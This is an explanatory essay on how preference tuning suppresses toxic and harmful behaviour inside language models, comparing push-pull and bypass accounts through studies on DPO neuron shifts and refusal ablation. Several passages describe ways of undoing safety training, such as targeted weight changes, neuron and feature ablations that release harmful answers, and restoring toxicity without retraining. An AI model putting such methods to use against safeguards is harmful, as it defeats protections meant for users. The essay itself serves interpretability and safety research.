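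Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, coordinates its changes by moving each weight a little in the direction that would reduce the training error. Training a model to produce insults would therefore tend to strengthen the push and weaken the pull at the same time. Training on arithmetic would coordinate the changes for a different purpose, so at first it might affect insults as little as random changes would.

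Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the damage from unrelated training need not stay small. In their theory, a model's alignment is sensitive to changes in only a few of the many directions in which its weights can move. A random update barely touches these directions, and unrelated training may also avoid them at first. But the training objective is curved, so the direction of steepest descent changes as the weights move, and this can turn the path towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them then grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so at least with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time would multiply it by at least 16.

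This law applies only early in training, and only if the curvature turns the path that way. Springer and colleagues could not check that condition directly in their language models because the calculation required too much computation. Their argument doesn't depend on how the model suppresses a behaviour, so it applies equally to bypass and opposition.

They also cite an experiment in which changing a chosen 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. A pull spread evenly over 100 neurons would not be this fragile, since losing any three would weaken it by only 0.36. The model's safety behaviour must have depended heavily on a small share of its weights, which makes it more vulnerable to targeted damage than the example with equal neurons.

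### When balance makes a neuron more reliable

Balance can also protect against noise. In *Balanced Excitation and Inhibition are Required for High-Capacity, Noise-Robust Neuronal Selectivity*, Rubin, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2017) studied a model neuron that has to fire for some input patterns and stay silent for others. Each of its N inputs has its own weight.

The neuron can solve this task in two ways. With weak weights of around 1/N, total excitation and total inhibition are each about as large as the threshold. With stronger weights of around 1/√N, both totals are far above the threshold but nearly cancel, and Rubin and colleagues call this solution balanced.

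Stronger weights make the patterns easier to tell apart. With 10,000 inputs and a threshold of 1, the difference between a typical pattern that should make the neuron fire and one that should not is around 0.01 for the weak solution and around 1 for the balanced one. Noise in the inputs passes through the same weights and grows with this difference, so both solutions can tolerate it. Noise from inside the neuron doesn't depend on the weights. At a level of 0.1, it would hide a difference of 0.01 but matter much less against a difference of 1.

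Rubin and colleagues also built memory networks from such neurons, and balanced weights kept the memories stable under about ten times as much internal noise. Most balanced solutions are still sensitive to noise, so the neuron has to learn one of the robust ones, and training with noise was enough to achieve this. Excitation and inhibition came to cancel almost completely when the neuron was trained with internal noise of 0.1, but not with noise of 0.01.

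A strong balance can withstand a lot of noise and still fail if the pull weakens. Multiplying the push of 10 and the pull of 12 by ten puts the net score 21 below the threshold instead of 3, so noise added to the total matters much less. But the behaviour now returns if the pull loses more than 17.5% of its strength, compared with 25% before.

The theory relies on features of nerve cells that transformers only partly share.

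| Assumption about the neuron | Does it hold in a transformer? |
|---|---|
| Its inputs are never negative | Roughly, for the outputs of simple MLP neurons, but not for the gated MLP layers in many recent models or for the residual stream |
| It is silent at rest and fires only above a threshold | Partly: there is no fixed threshold, but a behaviour must outscore its rivals |
| Each input is always excitatory or always inhibitory | No |
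| The overall strength of its weights has a limit | Roughly, if training penalises large weights |
| Some noise arises inside it | Mostly not while the model runs, though some training methods add noise |

Dale's principle is the rule that a neuron's outgoing connections all have the same sign. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the rule can help recurrent networks, in which neurons connect in loops, but that simply imposing it on artificial networks often makes them harder to train.

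Whether balance can arise also depends on assumptions about inputs and thresholds. Rubin and colleagues point out that their kind of balance could not occur in an earlier model with inputs centred on zero and a threshold of zero. Inputs that average zero produce no large average excitation for inhibition to cancel. The theory therefore explains what a strong balance would be good for, but gives little reason to expect ordinary tuning to create one.

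### Networks that need inhibition to stay stable

In some brain circuits, driving the inhibitory cells harder makes them fire less. If transformers behaved like this, an attempt to weaken the pull could strengthen it, and a release test would be very hard to interpret.

The effect, called a paradoxical response, occurs in inhibition-stabilised networks. Their excitatory cells excite one another so strongly that activity would grow out of control if inhibition didn't rise and fall with it. When an experimenter gives the inhibitory cells extra input, they briefly fire more and quiet the excitatory cells. The excitatory cells then excite one another less, so their activity drops further. The inhibitory cells lose more input from them than the experimenter added, and end up firing less than they did before.

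A small linear model shows when it happens. Suppose excitatory cells excite themselves with a weight of 1.5 and receive inhibition with a weight of 2, as in a simulation in *Control of Inhibition-Stabilized Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Networks with Homeostatic Plasticity*. Suppose also that they excite the inhibitory cells with a weight of 1. If the experimenter adds 3 units of input to the inhibitory cells, the changes in excitatory activity (ΔE) and inhibitory activity (ΔI), once the network settles, satisfy

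ΔE = 1.5 ΔE − 2 ΔI

ΔI = ΔE + 3

The solution is ΔE = −4 and ΔI = −1, so inhibitory activity falls. If the self-excitation weight is only 0.5, the solution is ΔE = −2.4 and ΔI = 0.6, so inhibitory activity rises and the paradox disappears.

Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, found the effect in awake mice. They stimulated inhibitory cells in the visual cortex with light while the mice looked at a plain grey screen. On average, these cells fired slightly more for about 13 milliseconds and then less than before the light came on. Very strong light made them fire more, as the theory predicts, because it quieted the excitatory cells so much that the network no longer needed inhibition to stay stable.

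The paradoxical response can also be hard to interpret in brains. Wu and Miller (2026) showed in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses* that a stable, isolated circuit responds paradoxically if and only if its effective self-excitation is above 1. But connections with other brain regions can create the response in a circuit below that level or eliminate it in one above it.

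All these cases involve loops, and a transformer has none while it processes a token. Weakening a pull neuron therefore cannot change that neuron's own input on the same token and make it more active. A release test on a transformer avoids this complication of experiments on the cortex, and a lack of such paradoxical responses is no evidence against opposition.

### Six predictions

Opposition leads to six predictions about tuned models, but bypass shares most of them. The release test separates the two most clearly.

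1. Harmful features survive tuning. This is wrong if restoring a feature's old activity in the tuned model no longer moves the answer towards the behaviour. Bypass also predicts that the features survive, but not that they are active when the model behaves well.

2. Weakening the pull releases the behaviour in proportion. The score along the harmful direction should rise by as much as the pull falls, even if the behaviour appears only once the score passes a threshold. The prediction fails if researchers remove the pull, rule out backup components, and find that the score has hardly moved. Bypass does not predict a release.

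3. The behaviour returns with less training than it first took. A tuned model that needs as much training as a similar model that never learned the behaviour would refute this. Bypass predicts fast relearning too, though perhaps with a slower start, because gradient descent barely changes the weights of inactive neurons. Good behaviour can leave a similar trace. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models that have lost their alignment regain it faster than they first acquired it.

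4. Changes shared by push and pull do little, and selective changes do much. Scaling both sides down together should leave the behaviour suppressed, while an equally large change to the pull alone should release it. If it makes no difference where the change falls, the prediction is wrong. Bypass also predicts that well-chosen changes will do more than random ones, but the effective changes would be those that reactivate the harmful feature.

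5. Restraint depends on context, as it does in fear extinction. If an unfamiliar kind of prompt still produces a push of 10 but a pull of only 8, the behaviour appears. The prediction fails if suppression holds equally well on prompts very different from those used in tuning, even though the harmful feature is active. Bypass predicts the same dependence, because the changes that keep a feature inactive may not work on unfamiliar prompts. This prediction follows less directly from opposition than the others do, since a pull that responded to the harmful feature itself would work in any context.

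6. Unrelated training lets the balance drift, because a transformer has nothing like inhibitory plasticity to restore it. The prediction fails if long training on other subjects changes the push and the pull substantially while the difference between them stays the same. Bypass also predicts that restraint can weaken, since further training may happen to reactivate the dormant feature.

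## Neurons before and after training against toxic text

Two studies looked for opposition directly by recording the same neurons before and after DPO trained models to avoid toxic text. In January 2024, Lee and colleagues concluded that tuning bypasses the neurons behind toxic language. Yang and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared in November 2025, concluded that those neurons explain little of the effect and that DPO balances small changes across the whole network. The models in both studies only continue text, so refusals don't complicate the comparison.

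### What DPO rewards

For a prompt *x* with a preferred continuation *y*⁺ and a rejected continuation *y*⁻, the DPO loss is

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, and π_ref is the probability from the frozen copy. The constant *β* sets how much a change in these ratios counts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make *L* smaller.

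At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected text, the bracket becomes about 1.39. With *β* at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the loss drops to 0.63. Weakening the push towards toxic words lowers the loss as much as strengthening the pull against them, if both change the probabilities by the same amounts.

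### Toxic neurons that survive tuning

Lee and colleagues worked with GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons each. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or harmless. The probe was 94% accurate, and they used its weights as a toxicity direction. They selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to this direction. Many of these vectors promote swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting a scaled copy of one of them from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

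For DPO, the researchers built 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while an algorithm steered it towards toxicity, as defined by the probe. The two therefore differed along much the same direction that the researchers later measured. This makes the effect of tuning easier to see, but ordinary preference data is much messier.

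Lee and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. Tuning lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. After tuning, it completed "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an obscenity. But tuning barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic neurons' input and output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction).

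Training changed how strongly the toxic neurons activated. On the same prompts, the residual stream now reached them with a fairly consistent offset, so it lined up less well with their input vectors. The offset came from tiny changes to a great many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons' output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of whatever the neuron adds. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and its output vector moves by −0.001 along some direction, its contribution in that direction rises by 0.0001. Fifty thousand such neurons would together move the stream by 5.

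Lee and colleagues could also make the tuned model toxic again without retraining it, so the capability had survived.

This is bypass, as when neuron A becomes inactive in the toy network. The strong form of the push-pull hypothesis requires the toxic neurons to keep pushing toward toxic output, but here they would be less active. The offset could still be called a kind of opposition, since earlier layers add something that cancels part of the stream before it reaches those neurons.

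The study found that after training, the toxic neurons were less active and the text was less toxic, but it did not measure how much of the drop in toxicity came from the drop in neuron activity.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on the same kind of pairs, along with three larger models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They scored each neuron by how far its contribution to toxicity had fallen:

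Δᵢ = ( *m*ᵢ **v**ᵢ before DPO − *m*ᵢ **v**ᵢ after DPO ) · **w**

Here **w** is the toxicity direction from a probe, scaled to length 1, and the activations *m*ᵢ are averages over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts. A positive Δᵢ means the neuron moved away from toxicity. The output vectors hardly changed, so Δᵢ is roughly the drop in activation times **v**ᵢ · **w**. If a neuron's activation falls from 0.50 to 0.48 and its output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with **w**, then Δᵢ is 0.006.

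They tested the bypass account with activation patching. In each untuned model, they took the 256 neurons whose output vectors aligned most closely with the toxicity direction and set each neuron's activation to its average in the tuned model. If those neurons explained the effect of DPO, the patched model should have produced about as little toxic text as the tuned one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, it did not come close. The untuned model had a toxicity score of 0.496 and the tuned model 0.241, a drop of 0.255. Patching the 256 toxic neurons lowered the score only to 0.488, which is about 3% of that drop. The equivalent figures were 2.5% for Gemma, 16.5% for Mistral and 24% for GPT-2. (The scores come from a different toxicity classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used, so the GPT-2 numbers don't match theirs.)

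| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Untuned, with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Untuned, with all neurons that moved away from toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Untuned, with all neurons that moved towards toxicity patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

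For GPT-2, the patch may even overstate the toxic neurons' effect. Most of the 100 neurons best aligned with toxicity had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO, so they presumably contribute to toxic text through brief bursts of activation. Fixing them at their averages removes these bursts, which is close to ablating the neurons, yet the model kept most of its toxicity.

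### Four groups that may be only two

Yang and colleagues next sorted every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, about half of each network, into four groups. The groups depended on whether a neuron's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation before DPO was positive or negative. They described two of the groups as toxic neurons whose activations fall and the other two as "anti-toxic" neurons whose activations rise.

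For the push-pull hypothesis, what matters is the product of the two signs. A neuron that points away from toxicity but has a negative activation adds to toxicity, so it is part of the push. The table sorts the groups accordingly. (The fourth column assumes that the neuron's activation doesn't change sign, which is reasonable when the shifts are small.)

| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Role before DPO | Effect of DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
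|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Push | Weaker push | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| Away from it | Negative | Push | Weaker push | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Pull | Stronger pull | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Away from it | Positive | Pull | Stronger pull | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |

The researchers patched the groups into the untuned models one after another, in the order of the table. Llama's score went from 0.496 to 0.488, 0.465, 0.391 and finally 0.278. The two groups with a weaker push account for 12% of the drop that DPO produced, and the two with a stronger pull for another 73%. In the other models, the weaker push accounts for 98% of the drop in GPT-2, 62% in Gemma and 63% in Mistral. By this measure, the results support opposition in Llama and something closer to bypass in the other three.

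That reading is shaky, because the effect of a group seems to depend heavily on when it was patched. The three larger models have gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms:

*m*ᵢ = σ(**k**ᵢ · **x**) × (**u**ᵢ · **x**)

Here **x** is the residual stream and σ is now the layer's activation function. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) points out that reversing the signs of both **u**ᵢ and the output vector **v**ᵢ leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying **u**ᵢ by any nonzero number and dividing **v**ᵢ by the same number preserves the output. So a neuron that points towards toxicity with a positive activation could equally well point away from it with a negative one, without changing what the network computes.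 Plain MLP layers like GPT-2's don't have this symmetry.

In the gated models, the four groups therefore reduce to two, and which of two labels a neuron gets depends arbitrarily on how training began. Consistent with this, Llama has 25.4% and 25.5% of neurons in the two push groups and 24.4% and 24.6% in the two pull groups. The pairs match just as closely in Gemma and Mistral, but not at all in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues attribute the many negative activations to activation functions that dip below zero. That explains GPT-2, where 87% of neurons have negative average activations, but in the gated models the share is almost exactly 50%, as expected if **u**ᵢ · **x** is negative as often as positive.

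The push group patched second always had a larger effect than the one patched first, though the two differ only in their labels and should have about the same effect. In Mistral, the first group lowered the score by 0.005 and the second by 0.195. In Gemma the figures were 0.018 and 0.133, and in Llama 0.008 and 0.023. This is probably because of the S-shaped curve from the toy network. A shift does little to the text until a toxic word is about to lose its lead over the alternatives. The pull groups were always patched last, when a further shift may have had more effect. Patching them first would show whether Llama depends more on pull than on push.

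The symmetry also affects the search for toxic neurons. Choosing the 256 neurons that point most closely towards toxicity leaves out those that point in the opposite direction, which promote toxic words when their activations are negative. Yang and colleagues found that some of the strongest "anti-toxic" output vectors, once reversed, correspond to swear words. They took this as a sign that DPO promotes anti-toxicity, but in a gated model such a neuron is as much a toxic neuron as one that points towards toxicity. The estimates of 2.5% to 16.5% for the gated models may therefore be too low. GPT-2's estimate of 24% is less affected because its activations can't go far below zero.

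### Would chance produce the same pattern?

Some features of the four groups follow from how Yang and colleagues defined them. Any neuron that moves away from toxicity must fall into one of the four, so the groups will appear in every model after any kind of training. The definitions also require activations to fall in toxic neurons and rise in anti-toxic ones. If Δᵢ is positive and the output vector points towards toxicity, the activation must have dropped.

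The sizes of the groups could be informative, because they are not fixed in this way. Depending on the model, between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the rest moved towards it. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO delicately balances opposing effects, but fine-tuning might instead nudge every neuron at random, with a slight average drift away from toxicity.

Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons. If each were independently as likely to move towards toxicity as away from it, the share moving away would almost always be within 0.25 percentage points of 50%. The actual share was 53%, so there is probably some overall drift away from toxicity, though the neurons are not fully independent. If the shifts follow a bell curve, an average drift of only 7.5% of a standard deviation is enough to move 53% of neurons away from toxicity. The 58% in GPT-2 requires about 21%.

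Such a small drift would still dominate the total, because random shifts mostly cancel. Measured in typical shifts, the random part of Llama's total would be around 700 in either direction, while the drift would add up to about 34,000. Counted separately, the shifts away from toxicity would total about 200,000 and the shifts towards it about 166,000. On a chart, these would look like two large, nearly balanced opposing effects, even though the shifts towards toxicity would be noise and would not be counterbalancing anything.

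Chance also accounts for the equal groups in Llama. If the direction of a neuron's output vector and the sign of its activation are both coin tosses, each group gets 25%. In the other models, more than half of the neurons that moved away from toxicity had been part of the push, but a general shrinking of activations towards zero would also produce this majority. Shrinking weakens both push and pull, so the neurons that move away from toxicity are more often those that pushed. The paper measures this shrinking by correlating a neuron's shift with its original activation, and the correlations rank the models in the same order as the excess of push neurons: 0.033 for Llama, 0.098 for Gemma, 0.263 for GPT-2 and 0.347 for Mistral. Four models are too few to prove that shrinking explains the excess, and Yang and colleagues consider the correlation itself a likely statistical artefact.

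They also checked whether DPO lowered activations more in neurons that pointed more towards toxicity. The correlations between toxicity and activation shift were between 0.001 and 0.004, and the paper's appendix concludes that the shifts are "largely random". This is hard to reconcile with the main text's description of delicate balancing.

Perhaps the clearest sign of chance comes from an analysis that the paper presents as a limitation. Because toxicity may not be a single direction, Yang and colleagues split it into three for GPT-2, roughly corresponding to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. On these directions, 74.7% of output vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had moved away from toxicity on one direction and towards it on another. Yang and colleagues concluded that coherent groups were impossible to identify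 this way. Both figures are close to the 75% that would be expected if the sign on each direction were decided by a separate coin toss, since three tosses all match a quarter of the time.

The patching results are stronger evidence, but selection affects them as well. Yang and colleagues chose which neurons to patch by whether training had moved them toward or away from toxicity. A separate classifier judged the text, and patching the neurons that had moved toward toxicity made it more toxic, so the result isn't wholly circular. Movement along the toxicity direction does seem to affect what the models write. But random shifts from any training would move about as many neurons away from toxicity as toward it, and patching only those that moved away might also make the text less toxic.

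Patching only the helpful half leaves out everything that worked against it, so it should reduce toxicity much more than DPO did. In the calculation for Llama, the helpful half moves nearly six times as far as the whole. After patching, GPT-2 and Mistral were less toxic than after DPO, but Llama and Gemma were slightly more toxic. Either changes outside the MLP neurons matter, or replacing prompt-dependent activations with averages loses something, or the neurons' projections poorly predict what the model will write.

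*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. It shows that probes can find apparent signs of sentiment in a language model with random weights, and argues that researchers should test their explanations against explicit alternatives of this kind. For DPO, a suitable control would train the same model on the same pairs, but with the preferred and rejected labels swapped in a random half of them. That would change the neurons without teaching the model to avoid toxic text. Researchers could then sort the neurons into the four groups and patch those that happened to move away from toxicity. If the neurons shifted as much as in the real experiment and patching reduced toxicity about as well, the four groups would be weak evidence of how DPO works.

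Even a clear difference from the control would not establish opposition, because Yang and colleagues measured a balance between *changes*, whereas the push-pull hypothesis is about a balance between *contributions*. A neuron that moved towards toxicity may be a pull neuron that weakened. Testing the strong form of the hypothesis would require adding up the whole push and the whole pull before and after DPO, then running a release test that returns only the pull neurons in the tuned model to their old activations. The published patches all go from the tuned model into the untuned one, so they can show which changes are enough to reduce toxicity, but not which ones the tuned model depends on.

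### Imitating DPO and the "thin mask"

Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect of DPO without any training. They lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity by 1% of their size and raised those of neurons pointing away from it by 1%. Adjusting 55% of Llama's neurons this way lowered its toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO, although its continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text a little less well (0.196 against 0.221 on a measure of word overlap). Adjusting 80% lowered the toxicity score to 0.045.

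The edit works because every change is meant to lower toxicity, whereas most of the shifts under DPO cancel out. In Mistral, DPO moved a typical neuron's activation by about 17%, yet changing 55% of neurons by 1% reduced toxicity more than DPO did. This supports the idea that a slight coordinated drift is enough. But changing half of the neurons by 5% worked less well in all four models than changing 55% of them by 1%, though the total change is about four and a half times as large. In Mistral, the larger edit gave a toxicity score of 0.264 and the smaller one 0.125. If toxicity followed the sum of the neurons' projections, the larger edit should have reduced it far more.

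The paper infers from the small, widely spread shifts that "pre-trained harmful capabilities are merely thinly masked", and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. Neither study tested this by disrupting tuned models at random. Most random disruptions would probably do little, since independent errors mostly cancel out. Undoing a random tenth of the shifts would remove about a tenth of the drift.

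A small change from training does not imply that a large push toward toxic text remains underneath. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", the untuned GPT-2 already ranked "work" second, after the obscenity, so a slight change could put it first. The two options may have been close from the start, in which case the change was small because there was little to counteract on that prompt.

### A single direction for every prompt

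Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, offer a simpler account, in which DPO mostly adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the prompt. They tuned Llama-2-7B on two general sets of preference data and measured how the final layer's activity shifted. For most held-out prompts, the cosine similarity between the prompt's shift and the average shift was well above 0.9. Adding a vector in this direction to the untuned model made its answers more like the tuned model's, and subtracting the average shift from the tuned model nearly restored the old behaviour.

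The subtraction adds less evidence than it seems to. If the shift is nearly the same on every prompt, subtracting it in the final layer must nearly restore the original activity, from which the model directly computes its next-token probabilities. The paper's mathematical argument is also narrower than its conclusion. It starts from the fact that the gap between two tokens' logits depends on the final activity along one direction, the difference between the two tokens' vectors, so a different pair of tokens gives a different direction. *MetaSteer* (2026), which builds on the paper's result, states it only for a single pair of next tokens and treats a single added vector as an approximation. The argument also covers only the end of the network, so it doesn't show what happened in earlier layers.

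Still, a shared direction fits well with the other two studies. Lee and colleagues found a fairly consistent offset in GPT-2. A slight drift across hundreds of thousands of neurons would produce such an offset, even if each neuron's shift looked random. A shared direction fits less well with the strong form of the push-pull hypothesis, which requires something like detailed balance. A vector that is nearly the same for every prompt doesn't grow with the harmful feature, so a strong enough push could still overcome it.

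### Other behaviours and other tuning methods

Yang and colleagues expect to find the same four groups when DPO trains models against bias or misinformation, because DPO always contrasts two kinds of answer. The definitions of the groups guarantee that they will appear, but not that their sizes or the effects of patching would differ from chance. Nobody appears to have published a neuron-by-neuron replication on another behaviour or with another tuning method.

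The closest work is a broader comparison by Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They applied six tuning methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general preference data, and tested how easily a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO and GRPO made this easier, while PPO and SimPO left it about the same. DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models, but apparently for different reasons. With DPO, features that the tuned and untuned models shared had rotated to new directions, and with ORPO many of these shared features had become weaker.

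Weaker features could indicate bypass, but they could also indicate damage to the model. One model's score on a test of general ability fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO. The study changed only the attention layers' weights, so the MLP neurons' output vectors did not change, and the models had already been instruction-tuned. Sinha and colleagues did no ablation or patching and describe their results as diagnostic, not causal. The comparison therefore can't confirm or refute either account of toxicity, but it gives a reason not to assume that every tuning method affects a model's features the way DPO does.

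## Switching off the neurons behind refusal

Experiments on refusal take something away from a tuned model to see whether the old behaviour comes back, which neither of the toxicity studies did. Researchers look for the neurons that a chat model depends on to refuse harmful requests, set them to zero without adding anything, and read what the model writes instead. This is the closest anyone has come to running a release test on a language model's refusals.

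These experiments don't exactly match the push-pull question because they start from the refusal and work backwards to whatever produces it, whether that is opposition or redirection. They also rarely measure the harmful feature itself.

### Scoring the choice to refuse

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, on a small chat model called Qwen3-4B. They concentrated on the first word of the answer. Refusals tend to open with words such as "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". The refusal gap is the difference between the two groups' average logits:

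*F* = (average for refusal words) − (average for compliance words)

If refusal words have an average score of 14 and compliance words 9, the gap is 5 and the model will probably refuse. In three model families, the sign of the gap correctly predicted whether the model would refuse on 94–100% of harmful prompts.

Each MLP neuron adds its activation *m*ₙ times a fixed number *c*ₙ to the gap, where *c*ₙ measures how far its output vector favours refusal words over compliance words. To find the neurons that matter for refusal, Liu and colleagues ran each harmful prompt twice, once as written and once in an altered form that made the model worse at recognising the harm. They defined a neuron's signed importance as

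*I*ₙ = *c*ₙ × (*m*ₙ on the altered prompt − *m*ₙ on the original)

Suppose *c*ₙ is 0.5 and the activation drops from 4 to 1 when the model fails to detect the harm. The importance is then 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5, which means the drop in this neuron's activation reduces the gap by 1.5. A neuron's importance is zero if its activation doesn't change or if it has no effect on the choice of words.

They used 16 harmful prompts to pick the 50 neurons with the largest scores, out of 350,208. Almost all were in the last fifth of the network. Zeroing them reduced the refusal gap by 64%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, the reduction was 57%. Copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless requests they tried.

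Switching off the 50 neurons lowered the score along the refusal direction by 37.9, close to the 38.5 expected from adding up their contributions. Some agreement is inevitable because the residual stream is a sum and these neurons are near the end of it. But the close match means that no later component made up for the loss, at least on the first word. Judged by the score alone, this looks like a successful release test, but whether the model went on to give harmful answers matters more.

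### Warnings in place of refusals

Switching off the neurons rarely made the model comply with harmful requests. Liu and colleagues set the 50 neurons to zero and collected answers to 520 such requests. The wording of the refusal changed in 80% of cases, but they classified only three answers as complying, and all three still included a disclaimer about illegality. The most common change, in 296 cases, was from a stock refusal to a warning. When asked for a hacking tutorial, the intact model replied that it was "unable to assist with that request". The ablated model instead explained that hacking is illegal, violates privacy and can have severe legal consequences, but gave no instructions.

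Another 96 responses changed from refusals to answers the researchers labelled unclear. Some of them began to do what the user had asked. When the request was for climate change denial, for example, the ablated model wrote the title "The Climate Change Myth" and started an article. Counting all 96 as compliance would raise the compliance rate from 0.6% to 19%. The true rate may be higher than 0.6%, but it is below 19% because some of these answers changed course after a few lines.

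Adding a third option to the toy network shows how the gap between refusal and compliance can shrink so much without producing a harmful answer. Suppose a stock refusal scores 8, a warning 6 and compliance 2, so the model gives the stock refusal 88% of the time. Removing neurons that contribute 4 to the stock refusal cuts the gap by two-thirds, from 6 to 2. But the model mostly switches to the other way of declining, giving the warning 87% of the time and complying less than 2% of the time.

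So in Qwen3-4B these neurons control how the model refuses, but most of its restraint comes from something else. Liu and colleagues attribute it to knowledge from pretraining, because the warnings persisted even when they ablated 500 neurons. But the ablation left everything else that tuning changed in place, so the warnings might come from pretraining, tuning, or both. Giving the same requests to the pretrained model would help settle this.

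This result counts against the strong form of the push-pull hypothesis, because switching off the best candidate for the pull mostly didn't lead to harmful answers. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since the real pull could be in components that the search missed.

One table in the same paper seems to contradict this. It reports that ablating the 50 neurons flipped 12 of 14 refused prompts to compliance. At the rate found in the 520 requests, the expected number would be less than 0.1. Liu and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, which probably count different things. The wording changed in 80% of the 520 answers, so a cruder test that treats any answer without a stock refusal as compliance would be expected to find about 11 flips in 14. The table's figures support this reading, because the refusal gap fell by only 49% in that test (they calculated it slightly differently there) and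 was still positive on average, which normally predicts a refusal.

The definition matters even more for larger ablations. Setting 1,000 neurons to zero flipped all 14 prompts and changed the sign of the gap. But Liu and colleagues also describe the model's deepest layer of restraint, in which it argues against harmful requests on factual grounds, as "indestructible". Both statements can be true only if many of the 14 flipped answers were not harmful.

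Other studies have also found that a model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) ablated 0.1% of MLP neurons in eight tuned Llama and Qwen models. Refusals, which they counted by keyword, fell by 36% to 98%, and by more than half in six of the eight models. But harmfulness scores, assigned by another language model, rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models.

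Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, saw much the same change of wording in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating SAE features late in the network turned answers that began "I cannot" into third-person warnings. Ablating features in a middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but a judge's rating of compliance rose by only 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5. They could also change the wording without stopping the refusals. When they steered the model with a direction for harmful content while it was declining to reveal its own instructions, it used four times as many words about danger and illegality but still refused more than 80% of the time. They tested only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

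Some ablations do release harmful answers. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues used a classifier to label answers as harmful or not, so a change of wording alone should not count as harm. After ablation, the rate of harmful answers to 861 prompts was 70% in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-2-2B. They had selected the features by whether ablating them changed the model's answers to these same prompts, which partly accounts for the high rates, but the models were clearly able to give harmful answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, also cite a study in which a single neuron was enough to bypass a model's safety training. The finding of 3 in 520 may therefore reflect one set of neurons in Qwen3-4B more than refusal in general.

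Prakash and colleagues also found backup components, which make it harder to interpret an ablation that fails to release harmful answers. Of the 110 features they had identified in Llama, 77 were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Yet when the researchers left such features out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers dropped from about 600 to 372. The inactive features must have switched on when others were ablated, and restored the refusal.

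### Gatekeepers and amplifiers

Liu and colleagues divide their 50 neurons into two groups, which form the push-pull architecture they report. The 22 "gatekeepers" have a positive *c*ₙ and, in their account, promote refusal. The 28 "amplifiers" have a negative *c*ₙ and suppress compliance. But by their own definition, a neuron with a negative *c*ₙ pushes towards compliance, which is the opposite of the role they give the amplifiers.

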